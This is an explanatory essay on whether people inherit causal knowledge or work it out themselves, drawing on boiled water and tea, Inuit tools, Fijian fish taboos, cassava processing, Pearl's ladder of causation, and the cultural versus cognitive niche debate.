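# How causal knowledge passes between generations, and what each learner must find out alone

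## What it means to inherit causal knowledge

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what causes what, such as that frost kills seedlings or that boiling makes water safe to drink. People rely on it whenever they act to get a result. Each person finds out some of it alone and learns some from other people, and anthropologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the proportions. They also disagree about whether an understanding of causes can pass from one person to another, or whether each learner has to build it from what others supply.

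Nearly everyone knows that boiling makes water safe, but hardly anyone has checked. Who found this out, and what exactly does a person receive when they learn it from others?

### Who found out that boiling works

It is hard to say who discovered that boiling water makes it safer to drink. More than two thousand years ago, Greek physicians recommended boiling rainwater because it otherwise smelled bad and made people hoarse. In eighteenth-century England, much of the population began boiling water to make tea, not for safety. *For Want of a Cup* (Antman, 2022) estimates how this affected death rates by comparing English parishes before and after Parliament cut the tax on tea from 119 to 12.5 percent in 1784. Nobody at the time measured water quality, so the study uses a parish's elevation and the number of nearby rivers as proxies. Mortality fell further in the parishes that probably had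 worse water. When tea imports rose, deaths from water-borne diseases fell, while deaths from other diseases showed no similar decline.

Most people in those years blamed epidemics on miasmas, clouds of noxious air. In the 1840s, William Budd and John Snow argued that typhoid and cholera spread through contaminated water, and the dispute continued until Snow's study of the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Tea drinkers had benefited for some sixty years before anyone could explain why.

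*Individual learning* is finding something out through one's own observation, trial or experiment, as Snow did. *Social learning* is acquiring behaviour or belief from others by watching them, copying them, or accepting what they teach or say, as people did when they took up tea because their neighbours drank it.

People also learn different kinds of things. A *procedure* is an instruction without an explanation of why it works, such as "pour boiling water over the leaves". A *causal model* is a representation of what depends on what, which people can use to predict the results of actions nobody has tried. A practice has *causal opacity* when it works for reasons its users do not know. Tea drinking was a highly opaque way of avoiding dysentery, because tea drinkers did not know that it protected them.

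A procedure and a causal model can lead to the same behaviour for years and differ only when circumstances change. Current official advice on boiling water illustrates the difference. *Variance among Public Health Agencies' Boil Water Guidance* (Dorris, Miko and colleagues, 2025) compared the instructions of five public health agencies and found that they differ. The World Health Organization says people can take the pot off the heat as soon as the water reaches a rolling boil. Other agencies advise a full minute, and some advise longer at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. Yet microbes start to die well below the boiling point. Studies of pasteurization at 60–85°C typically find that at least 99.9 percent of most gut pathogens are gone after between one second and thirty minutes. Boiling is a target that people can recognise without a thermometer.

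Someone who has this model can work out things that don't follow from the words "boil your water". Water that stays hot enough for long enough is safe even if it never bubbles, which is useful to know when fuel is short. Boiling still makes water safe in Denver, where it boils at about 94°C. Pouring a cup of unboiled water into the pot afterwards makes it unsafe again. The experts' model has gaps too. Few studies have measured how fast pathogens die at or near the boiling point, so the agencies extrapolate from data on cooler water.

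*Drink Boiled Water*, by the anthropologist Nichter, describes how villagers in Sri Lanka used an instruction that came without the causal model behind it. Health workers had urged villagers to boil their drinking water for more than three decades. The villagers knew the advice, but one health inspector put the share of rural families who regularly followed it at under 10 percent. They did boil water for the sick, infants and pregnant women, but they sometimes added cool unboiled water to make it tepid, which can put germs back into the water. The villagers had a different model. They believed that hot or cold drinks can shock a weak body, and that boiling makes water "light" and therefore easy to digest. Given those beliefs, it made sense to cool boiled water with unboiled water and to reserve boiled water for the weak.

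### A practice, a belief, and the idea of cause

The claim that someone inherited causal knowledge may therefore mean different things. The person may have inherited a *practice*, such as boiling water or taking a herb, or a *particular causal belief*, such as the belief that heat kills what makes people ill. The claim may also refer to the *general concept of cause*, the idea that some things make other things happen and that a person can change one thing by changing another.

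*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) describes a failed health campaign in Peru that shows how these differ, based on fieldwork by the anthropologist Edward Wellin. A health worker named Nelida spent two years trying to persuade the housewives of Los Molinas, a village of two hundred families, to boil their drinking water. She concentrated on twenty-one families, visiting each between fifteen and twenty-five times, and eleven of them began boiling their water.

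One housewife, whom Rogers calls Mrs. A, boiled a pot of water every morning but did not understand germ theory. Local custom classed foods and drinks as "hot" or "cold", whatever their temperature, and held that a sick person must avoid the extremes. Unboiled water counted as very cold. Mrs. A had a sinus infection and thought of herself as ill, so she boiled her water. She had inherited the practice along with a causal belief that has nothing to do with microbes.

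Mrs. B was still an outsider in the village a generation after her family came down from the high Andes. She worried about lowland diseases and trusted Nelida, and she accepted Nelida's word that contaminated water was dangerous. Philosophers call this learning by *testimony*. Rogers doubts that she understood the health reasons and thinks she mainly wanted Nelida's approval. If that is right, she held the belief but could have inferred very little from it.

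Mrs. C refused. She wanted to know how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person, and how anything too small to see or feel could hurt a grown adult. These are good causal questions. Mrs. C plainly had the general concept of cause. She used it to test Nelida's explanation against what she already believed about water, size and harm, and she rejected the explanation.

How long a practice lasts can also depend on whether people accept the reason for it. In another Peruvian community, Arenal, the health department covered the public well with concrete in 1950 and fitted a hand pump, and bacteria counts dropped to reasonably safe levels. Wellin, in *Directed Culture Change and Health Programs in Latin America*, found that the townspeople valued the pump as a convenience and never took seriously the idea that their water might carry disease. They quarrelled over who should look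 after the pump and when people might use it, and somebody broke the handle, which made pumping slow and tiring. A little over two years after the work was finished, residents removed the pump and the concrete cover and went back to rope and pail. Disbelief in germs was only one cause, since money was short and the town was split into factions. Still, people who thought of the cover as protection would have had a reason to keep it when the pump failed.

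People must learn a large share of their particular beliefs about causes from others. *What Is Causal Cognition?* (Bender, 2020) gives the example of the common cold. Personal experience may give someone a reasonably accurate picture of which treatments go with which results, but the more elaborate their account of the underlying mechanism, the more of it they will have learned from other people. The general concept of cause may have a different origin, which is an old problem in philosophy. A society could pass on all its practices and particular beliefs and still depend on each child being born with the idea that things have causes, or constructing it.

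### An invented example: the bark

A community can watch carefully, report honestly and still pass on a false belief about causes. The following fictional example shows how.

Two hundred people fall ill. One hundred have a mild case, and 90 percent of them recover. The other hundred have a severe case, and 30 percent of them recover. Some of the sick chew a bark that has no effect on recovery. Eighty of the mild cases chew it, but only twenty of the severe cases do, perhaps because the very sick cannot keep it down.

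| | Took the bark | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Severe cases | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Everyone | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

The bark does not change the overall recovery rate. If all 200 patients took it, 90 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones would recover, which is 120 patients, or 60 percent. If nobody took it, 60 percent would also recover. But 78 percent of the patients who take the bark recover, compared with 42 percent of the rest, so anyone who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that it is very effective.

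Statisticians have a notation that distinguishes these figures. Let X be whether a person takes the bark and Y be whether the person recovers. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y among people who happen to have a given value of X, so here P(recover | takes bark) is 0.78. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody *sets* X by acting on it, which is called an *intervention*. Since half of the patients are mild cases and half severe, P(recover | do(take bark)) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, call any model causal if it treats actions differently from observations.

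The gap between 0.78 and 0.6 arises because severity is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both who takes the bark and who recovers. More data of the same kind would not remove the gap, because two hundred thousand patients with the same habits would again yield 78 and 42 percent, only more precisely. Lange and Kording point out that the observer needs either a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions, or prior knowledge about which causal explanations are plausible.

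The villagers could use either remedy. Somebody could toss a coin to decide who gets the bark, which breaks the link between severity and taking it, and both groups would then recover at about 60 percent. Or somebody could compare patients of equal severity and find that, with or without the bark, 90 percent of mild cases and 30 percent of severe cases recover. This comparison requires no experiment, but the observer must already know that severity matters, and a healer may well have learned that from an older healer. So even a person who infers causes from the record alone, without asking anybody about the bark, may be relying on inherited causal knowledge.

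### The model written out, and three kinds of question

A *structural causal model* writes this sort of story as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. With Z for severity and U, V and W for the noise, the village looks like this:

- Z = f(U): chance decides whether a case is mild or severe.
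- X = g(Z, V): severity and chance decide who takes the bark.
- Y = h(Z, W): severity and chance decide who recovers.

The bark is inert in the formal sense that its variable, X, does not appear in the equation for recovery. To work out the effect of giving the bark to everyone, one replaces the equation for X with "X = takes it" and leaves the other equations as they were. The calculation assumes that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Lange and Kording call this assumption modularity and warn that it does not always hold in ordinary life. For example, a villager who receives the bark from a respected healer may also rest more and eat better.

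The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about such a system on what he calls the *ladder of causation*. It has three rungs.

1. *Association.* What does seeing one thing suggest about another? How many of the people who take the bark recover? The answer is 78 percent, and watching is enough to get it.
2. *Intervention.* What would happen if someone acted? How many would recover if everyone received the bark? Here the answer is 60 percent.
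3. *Counterfactual.* Given what did happen, what would have happened otherwise? A woman took the bark and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

The woman's case shows why counterfactual questions get a rung of their own. Lange and Kording describe the standard method for answering them. The first step is to learn about the individual from what happened. Of the 78 takers who recovered, 72 were mild cases, so there is a 92 percent chance that hers was mild. The second step is to hold her severity and her luck (the W in the equation) fixed, set X to "does not take it", and compute Y again. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so she still recovers with certainty. A patient chosen at random and not given the bark has a 60 percent chance of recovering.

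Statements that sound almost alike can belong to different rungs. "People who take the bark get better more often" is a first-rung statement and true in this village, while "The bark makes people better" is a second-rung statement and false. A child who hears the first from a grandmother and repeats the second to a grandchild has passed on a mistake, and everyday experience will keep seeming to confirm it, since most people who take the bark do recover. Language can also pass on true second-rung knowledge. In Lange and Kording's view, a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as a demonstration or direct experience.

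### The two claims

One side of the dispute holds that people inherit most of their causal knowledge, taking over practices and beliefs that earlier generations accumulated, often without learning why they work. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) explain human adaptation this way and call their explanation the *cultural niche hypothesis*.

The other side holds that learners must each work out causal knowledge for themselves, using what other people do and say as material for their own reasoning and trials. The evolutionary version of this view, the *cognitive niche hypothesis*, attributes human success to inferences about cause and effect. In Pinker's (2010) account, people play out these inferences in mental models of the world.

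## The case that people inherit practices they do not understand

The cultural niche hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the tools and customs people need to survive in a particular place are too complicated for anyone to invent in a lifetime. They come from *cumulative culture*, in which people keep improvements and build on them over generations. The second is that people often use these tools and customs without knowing why they work. Boyd and colleagues allow that some understanding may be passed on with a practice, but they think the practice does not depend on it.

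Evidence that knowledge accumulates over generations is not enough to show that people inherit practices they do not understand. Pinker and others who favour the cognitive niche accept that people learn from each other and that knowledge accumulates, but they argue that somebody works out why a new technique is better and the explanation spreads with it. So even if nobody could reinvent the kayak alone, kayak makers may understand kayaks perfectly well.

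### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

On King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, the winter months average between −25 and −35°C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, have lived there for centuries. In winter they hunted seals at the breathing holes the animals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter opened the hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of it with snow again and hung a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, showing that a seal had arrived.

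Inuit bows were just as intricate. The only wood was driftwood, which ruled out long bows, and short bows break easily because they bend more sharply. So the makers made the limbs thin and wide and lashed a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches.

Sir John Franklin set out from Britain in 1845 with two ships, a picked crew and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins. The Netsilik name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903–04. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew later completed the first traverse of the Northwest Passage.

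Boyd and colleagues treat such episodes as a natural experiment because the sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work things out. The experiment is imperfect because Franklin's men were ill, and two ships' companies arrived at once in country that Boyd and colleagues describe as unproductive, where Inuit groups were small. Amundsen had far fewer men to feed. Still, he spent about as long at the same island as Franklin's men did, and the obvious difference is that he asked the people who lived there. The Inuit may have given him procedures, explanations or both, so his success bears only on the first claim.

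A group that loses a technology provides a better test, because its members already live in the place and know what they are missing. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland and killed the older people who knew the most. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so the tools were lost too. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered there in 1853 and 1861, found people without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few char, though the streams were full of them.

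For forty years the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and bows existed, but nobody managed to make one. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, and the Polar Inuit took up the missing tools immediately. Their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their new kayaks were the large, broad kind that Baffin Islanders used, and the design took another half-century to return to the small, sleek West Greenland type.

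Besides removing knowledge, an epidemic leaves a small, weakened group with less time for trial and error and fewer experts to learn from. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich include these effects in their explanation in *The cultural evolution of technology*. In a small group, the best bowyer may die or attract no pupils, and his skill is lost. Most pupils also end up a little worse than their teachers, so a group needs many pupils if one of them is occasionally to do better. The evidence on group size is mixed. Across ten societies in Oceania, Kline and Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of marine foraging tools and more complex ones. Two analyses of an earlier dataset, mostly from northern North America, found no relationship, which Boyd and colleagues attribute to missing data on contact between groups.

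### How a tool can improve without insight

Boyd and colleagues argue that people can end up with designs no individual could devise, partly because they copy those who succeed. Suppose a man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait holding the sinew. The man copies all three features, though only the plait matters. As long as that plait reliably goes with powerful bows, it will spread, even if nobody knows why it works.

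This is learning by association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, and it can go wrong as it did with the bark. But a man who copies his uncle's bow also finds out how well it shoots. If the plait does nothing, his bow shoots no better than one without it, and others have little reason to copy him. People who chew the bark get no such correction, because most of them recover whether or not it works.

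Copiers can also combine parts from different people. An Inuit might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his own community and the plaiting from the best hunter in the next, and end up with a better bow than either of theirs. Medieval shipwrights in the Baltic hung a rudder on the sternpost, probably by combining the fixed side rudder of Norse trading ships with the new iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. At first the rudder sat in the turbulent water behind the hull and turned the ship poorly, and builders spent several centuries reshaping sterns and adding masts before it worked well.

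For why improvement comes in small steps, Boyd and colleagues borrow an argument that the geneticist Ronald Fisher made about mutations in 1930. Treat each design as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. A bow might have five: length, width, cross-section, taper and recurve (how far the unstrung limbs curve away from the archer). Suppose there is one best design, at distance d from the present bow, and that a bow shoots better the closer it is to the best. Now somebody changes the bow at random by an amount r. If θ is the angle between the direction of the change and the direction of the best design, the law of cosines gives the new distance:

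(new distance)² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The change helps only if this is less than d², which means that cos θ must be greater than r/2d. When r is tiny, that is nearly the same as cos θ > 0, which holds for half of all directions. As r grows, the change has to point into a narrower and narrower cone around the best design, and once r reaches 2d every direction overshoots. The formula gives these chances that a random change is an improvement:

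| Size of the change, compared with the distance to the best design | 5 traits | 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 46% | 40% |
| Half | 32% | 11% |
| Equal | 16% | 0.5% |
| Twice or more | 0% | 0% |

Someone who makes small changes to a reasonably good bow without understanding how it works will improve it almost half the time, though only slightly. Someone who starts from nothing needs large changes, which nearly always fail. A person who inherits a good bow skips that stage and can pass on any small improvement he makes.

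The argument assumes a smooth slope with a single peak, but many techniques have parts that help only in combination. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, model this with four steps for processing cassava, a root crop that can poison people with cyanide. Peeling removes about 50 percent of the cyanide present, cooking 45 percent and soaking 31 percent. Grating removes none on its own, but it breaks open the cells, and they assume for illustration that it makes soaking ten percentage points more effective. A community could adopt the four steps in 24 different orders. In half of them it adopts grating before soaking, when grating has no benefit and nobody has a reason to keep it.

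Fogarty and Hoyle also gave every combination of steps a random value. On average, only one order of adding the steps then improves the technique at every stage, however many steps it has, and in some cases no order does. Groups that improve separate parts and then combine them can get around some of these dead ends. So can a person who understands what grating does, who would need much less trial and error.

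Boyd and colleagues' historical example is the kayak keel of West Greenland. Hunters used to paddle hard at their prey and throw a harpoon straight over the bow. After guns arrived, people fired them only from land or from ice floes, because a kayak veered off course before a hunter could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. Then he fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail.

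Younger hunters copied Reimer anyway, perhaps because of his reputation. Their plates were cruder than his, and out of embarrassment they hid them under the waterline, where they turned out to hold the kayak steady enough for shooting. Over the next fifty years hunters refined the device into the modern keel. The decisive step was an accident, and people were copying the idea before it was any good. But Reimer knew what problem he wanted to solve, and he borrowed a part that he had seen steer other boats. The cognitive niche hypothesis can easily explain his contribution.

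### Do the users really lack the explanation?

Boyd and colleagues point out that in many societies adults discourage children's questions and rarely explain what they are doing, and that children copy even steps that look unnecessary. They also cite several practices that protect people who don't know why the practices work. The best studied case comes from Fiji.

Tropical reef fish can carry ciguatera, a toxin that microscopic algae produce and that builds up in large predators. It can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk, and only laboratory tests can detect it in a fish. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where 58 percent of adults remembered having fish poisoning at least once. More than 87 percent of mothers said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, which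 everyone else eats regularly. The women's recalled rate of fish poisoning was 7.0 percent a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3 percent in pregnancy and 2.7 percent while breastfeeding.

These figures rely on memory, and almost every woman kept the main taboos, so there was no group of taboo-breakers to compare them with. Henrich and Henrich accept that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding might have lowered the rates. The evidence that the women inherited the taboos is stronger. When interviewers asked how they had learned them, 77 percent mentioned their mother, 61 percent a grandmother and only 4 percent their own experience.

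It is less clear whether the women lack the explanation. Boyd and colleagues write that the women share the taboos but explain them quite differently. *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) gives a fuller account, in which the women agreed that eating a forbidden species would damage the baby's health but disagreed about what form the damage would take. When asked to list forbidden foods, 80 percent named "poison fish" or "big fish" as a category, and many named both. Moray eel, barracuda and rock cod count locally as poison fish. Sixty-eight percent of mothers could cite a case in which breaking a taboo had hurt a baby, though they often cited the same few cases at second hand.

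These women have a fairly good causal model for the poison fish. They understand that the fish contains a poison that harms the child, though their model leaves out the algae and the chemistry. For sharks and turtles they have something closer to a bare rule, since nobody on Yasawa classes these as poison fish. Henrich and Henrich also note that the cases people reported could not have taught anyone to avoid rock cod, sharks or red snapper in pregnancy, so the rule covers animals that the villagers' own evidence does not.

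About a fifth of the women extended the taboo to freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich think these women had heard conflicting advice and reasoned from the moray eel, which they saw as similar. On this account, the women drew a mistaken causal inference from inherited premises.

The chili pepper example has held up less well. Infants and other primates dislike chili, yet people learn to enjoy it, and Boyd and colleagues suggest that it protected cooks in the Americas from germs in meat that they didn't know existed. The evidence comes from Billing and Sherman (1998), who counted the spices in 4,578 meat recipes from 36 countries and compared them with climate. Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021) checked the idea against more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines. They found that hotter countries do have spicier food, but they found no good reason to think that infection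 explains the pattern. Neighbouring and related cultures share both recipes and conditions, which makes such correlations hard to interpret. If chili gave people little protection, it is not an example of a practice whose benefits they failed to understand.

The benefit is much better established for maize. Native American cooks added lye, ash or lime to maize, and Henrich and Henrich cite work by Katz and colleagues (1974) showing that this frees niacin, a vitamin that the body can't otherwise get from the grain. People who live mainly on untreated maize risk pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. No cook could have known about niacin before chemists identified it, but cooks may have had a good reason of their own for using lime, such as taste or texture.

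The dispute over manioc centres on whether people follow a practice they do not understand. Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day processing the bitter, poisonous kind, and the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide drops at every stage. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich concentrates on the last stage. Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the cyanide, but what remains could cause goitre or nerve damage years later. Letting the manioc rest for a few more days removes it. Hardly anyone could trace an illness back to a skipped rest, so Henrich concludes that the women follow the custom on faith.

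Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Dufour whether resting the cassava changes the flavour. She replied that it gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that the step is "costly in time, but not effort". Anyone can notice the benefits of the laborious early steps, which remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* describes a 2017 outbreak in Uganda in which symptoms began a few hours after the meal.

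Mercier and Morin give a good reason to doubt that people follow customs on blind faith, but not to doubt that people follow customs they don't understand. Tukanoan women who wait because it makes better bread still don't know that waiting protects them from slow poisoning, much as English tea drinkers didn't know that their habit protected them from dysentery. Mercier and Morin also admit that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they already followed the custom. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures, which would help to settle whether the taste or the custom came first.

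Guesswork could easily go wrong with cassava, since the obvious remedy is to cook the root. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a food-safety review, reports that boiling or frying fresh roots leaves half or more of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzymes that break down the toxic compounds. When a method prevents poisoning, people may not know that this is its purpose. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's article quotes the doctor Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the district knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. After a terrible harvest, hungry farmers who had sold their processed cassava ate the roots straight from the field.

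Boyd and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that they do not know how well people understand the technologies they depend on. They think the truth may lie somewhere between explanations spreading with every innovation and people copying random variations that happen to go with success.

### What the view concedes

Understanding helps even on Boyd and colleagues' account. Someone who knows how a bow works won't bother to copy its colour, whereas a pure copier takes on the colour, the thickness and whatever else the good archer happens to do. These extras add noise and slow improvement. Individual learning matters most when an innovation is new. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) point out that copying successful people is a weak force while an innovation is rare,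 because few people have it and few can compare it with the alternatives. Until it becomes more common, it depends on individuals who try things for themselves.

The same habit also spreads bad practices. Someone who will follow a custom against their own judgement will follow a harmful one too, unless the harm is obvious. Prestige can make this worse. Boyd and colleagues suggest that admiration for those who take great risks or make great sacrifices may explain why people die climbing icy mountains.

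Food taboos in pregnancy can protect mothers and babies or harm them. On Yasawa, women give up fish that might poison the baby. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which women give up milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables, and links such taboos to malnutrition in mothers and babies. A woman who has inherited only the rule, not the reason for it, can hardly tell which kind of taboo she is following.

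## The case that each learner must reason about causes

Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat comes from organisms with defences against being eaten. Prey animals run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. Most species overcome these defences only by evolving, over many generations. In 1987 John Tooby and Irven DeVore suggested that humans overcome them by cooperating and by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter who works out how a trap might hold an animal can build it, watch it fail and change it within a week, which is too quick for the prey species to evolve a defence.

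Tooby and DeVore called this opportunity the cognitive niche, and Pinker develops the idea in *The cognitive niche*. People have intuitive theories of how objects move, how living things grow and what other people want. Within one lifetime, they can use these theories to imagine what an action would do, make a tool, and adjust it if it works poorly.

Pinker's example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. Hunters light a smoky fire at the mouth of a burrow and fan the smoke inside. They look for smoke rising from other exits and seal those with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed, a man tied a knot in a long vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled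 it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. The others dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try.

The men clearly understood what they could infer from the vine. Pinker says that the hunters inherited some of their reasoning and improvised the rest, but the passage he quotes does not record whether the man had seen the trick before or had just thought of it.

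In Pinker's account, social learning spreads the effort of discovery across many people. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Language makes such teaching easy, so people don't have to repeat each other's trial and error. This account assumes that the listener understands what the speaker passes on, which Boyd and colleagues dispute. Pinker proposes to test his theory by looking for signs of natural selection in genes that affect intelligence, language and social life. Such a test could show that reasoning was useful to our ancestors, but it would not show whether a person who copies a bow understands how it works.

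### Can people copy a tool without understanding it?

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) agree with Boyd and colleagues that nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything that survival requires. They argue that cumulative culture is possible because everyone can understand each piece of that knowledge.

*Technical reasoning* is causal reasoning about physical objects and tools. A knife cuts a tomato because it is harder, sharper and thinner than the tomato. Someone who understands this relation can apply it to a saw and a plank, and can picture the cut before making it. People learn such principles from experience, including watching others, and usually find them hard to put into words.

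The argument that copying depends on this ability runs as follows:

1. Someone who watches another person use a tool sees a hand moving the tool and a tool acting on an object.
2. What the learner needs to reproduce is mainly the tool's effect on the object. The right hand movements follow from that, and they will differ with the knife and the tomato.
3. Complicated techniques consist of steps that depend on each other. A spear maker strikes a flake from a stone, uses it to cut a branch, and then carves the branch. A learner who sees what each step is for can remember the sequence and carry it out.
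4. So the amount that people can copy depends on what they already understand, and the same understanding allows them to improve what they have copied.

Osiurak and Reynaud compare someone learning from a tool user to someone listening to Einstein explain relativity. A listener who knows no physics may try hard to remember the explanation and still repeat almost none of it, while a physics student will remember much of it. On this view, researchers are wrong to treat copying and reasoning as alternatives.

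The nephew who copies every feature of his uncle's bow, useful or not, seems not to reason about causes. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that people can reason and still be wrong. Infants of six months seem to expect any contact with a support to hold an object up, and by nine months they take account of how its weight is distributed. The younger infants have a theory, though a wrong one, and the nephew may too. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute. If reasoning can lead to both good and bad copying, watching people copy is not enough to test the account, and researchers need a separate measure of how well each person reasons.

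Early stone tools provide some support. In a commentary on Osiurak and Reynaud, the psychologist Andrew Whiten points out that Acheulean handaxes hardly changed for more than a million years. Modern people need at least to imitate an expert to learn to make them, so the original makers could probably copy well. Whiten infers that they lacked the ability to invent better techniques. Based on Boyd and colleagues' argument about lost skills, small populations might also explain the stagnation.

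### Patients, towers and brain scans

The technical reasoning account began as an explanation of why some patients with damage to the left side of the brain can no longer use familiar tools properly. These patients tend to struggle with unfamiliar tools too, which they should still manage if they had only lost stored movements, such as the swing of a hammer. Both problems are associated with damage to area PF, a region of the left parietal lobe.

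Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, have roughly the opposite problem. Many cannot name a familiar tool or say what it is for, yet they can use it fairly well when they also have the object it works on. Given a screwdriver alone, a patient may use it to bore a hole. They have lost what their society taught them about the screwdriver, but they can still see what an object of that shape would do.

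Osiurak and Reynaud have also run transmission chains, experiments in which each participant inherits something from the one before. Chains of ten people built wire towers for height or paper aeroplanes for distance. People watched their predecessors in some chains and talked to them in others. Tests measured each person's technical reasoning and their ability to work out what others are thinking. The learner's technical reasoning best predicted how well the chains did, whether people watched or talked. When teacher and learner sat back to back and could only speak, the teacher's skill at working out what others think also predicted performance. However, someone who reasons well about wire will probably build a good tower with or without a predecessor, so the correlation does not show that good reasoners are better at copying.

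Researchers can use brain imaging to study people as they learn. Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, scanned people while they watched short videos. In the observation videos, someone made a tool without regard to the viewer. In the teaching videos, the maker helped the viewer, for example by pointing at a crucial part. The reverse engineering videos showed the tool at three stages of its making, so viewers had to infer the steps in between. Control videos showed someone moving objects. After each video, participants said whether it had shown toolmaking, and they were right almost 98 percent of the time.

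The researchers predicted that all three kinds of toolmaking video would activate area PF and a region of the left frontal lobe that they also associate with technical reasoning. Compared with the control videos, teaching activated both regions and observation activated area PF. Teaching also activated an area on the right side of the brain that helps people recognise when someone is trying to communicate. But the reverse engineering videos activated neither of the technical reasoning regions. This is a serious failure of the prediction, because a person who has only the finished object should need to reason most. Bluet and colleagues suspect that their videos did not elicit reverse engineering, since people normally take an object apart or turn it over in their hands. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

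The successful predictions have limits too. Nobody tested whether participants could make the tools afterwards, so the scans do not show that activity in area PF goes with better understanding. *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area* (2025) adds that the same region is also active in language tasks, which require no reasoning about objects, and that it might store the movements people use to handle tools. *The cortical thickness of the area PF of the left inferior parietal cortex* found that people with a thicker left area PF did better on a test of physical understanding. But skill at picturing shapes in space fully accounted for the link, so the region may serve a more general ability.

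The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes up this uncertainty in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, a reply to a 2022 article that Osiurak wrote with Nicolas Claidière and Giovanni Federico. She asks whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people in present-day Western societies tend to think when they watch tools in use. If it is a special process, it may have evolved alongside tools and helped them to improve. Heyes argues that brain scans cannot settle the question, because a specialised region may carry out a general-purpose process.

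Heyes also asks where technical reasoning comes from. It could be an instinct that develops in much the same way everywhere, or it could resemble literacy, which people acquire only through particular kinds of contact with others. Children in Vanuatu copy useless steps more faithfully than children in the United States do. If technical reasoning discourages such copying, then either cultures differ in how much technical reasoning they teach, or people everywhere use it only some of the time. The first possibility would change the dispute, because learners would still have to reason about causes for themselves, but they would have learned how to do so from earlier generations.

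### Different minds, the same answer

A daughter who makes baskets just like her mother's may have copied them closely, or she may have picked up a rough idea and arrived at the same design because it is the sensible way to make a basket. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues, including Olivier Morin, think the second process is very common. In what Sperber calls *cultural attraction*, people rebuild an idea each time they receive it, and their versions converge because they have similar minds and surroundings.

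Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, illustrate this with Cinderella. Hardly anyone repeats the story word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive because they are memorable and storytellers tend to put them back. For techniques, the physical world may account for much of this stability. Osiurak and Reynaud compare learners to sunflowers, which all turn the same way because they follow the sun, without imitating each other.

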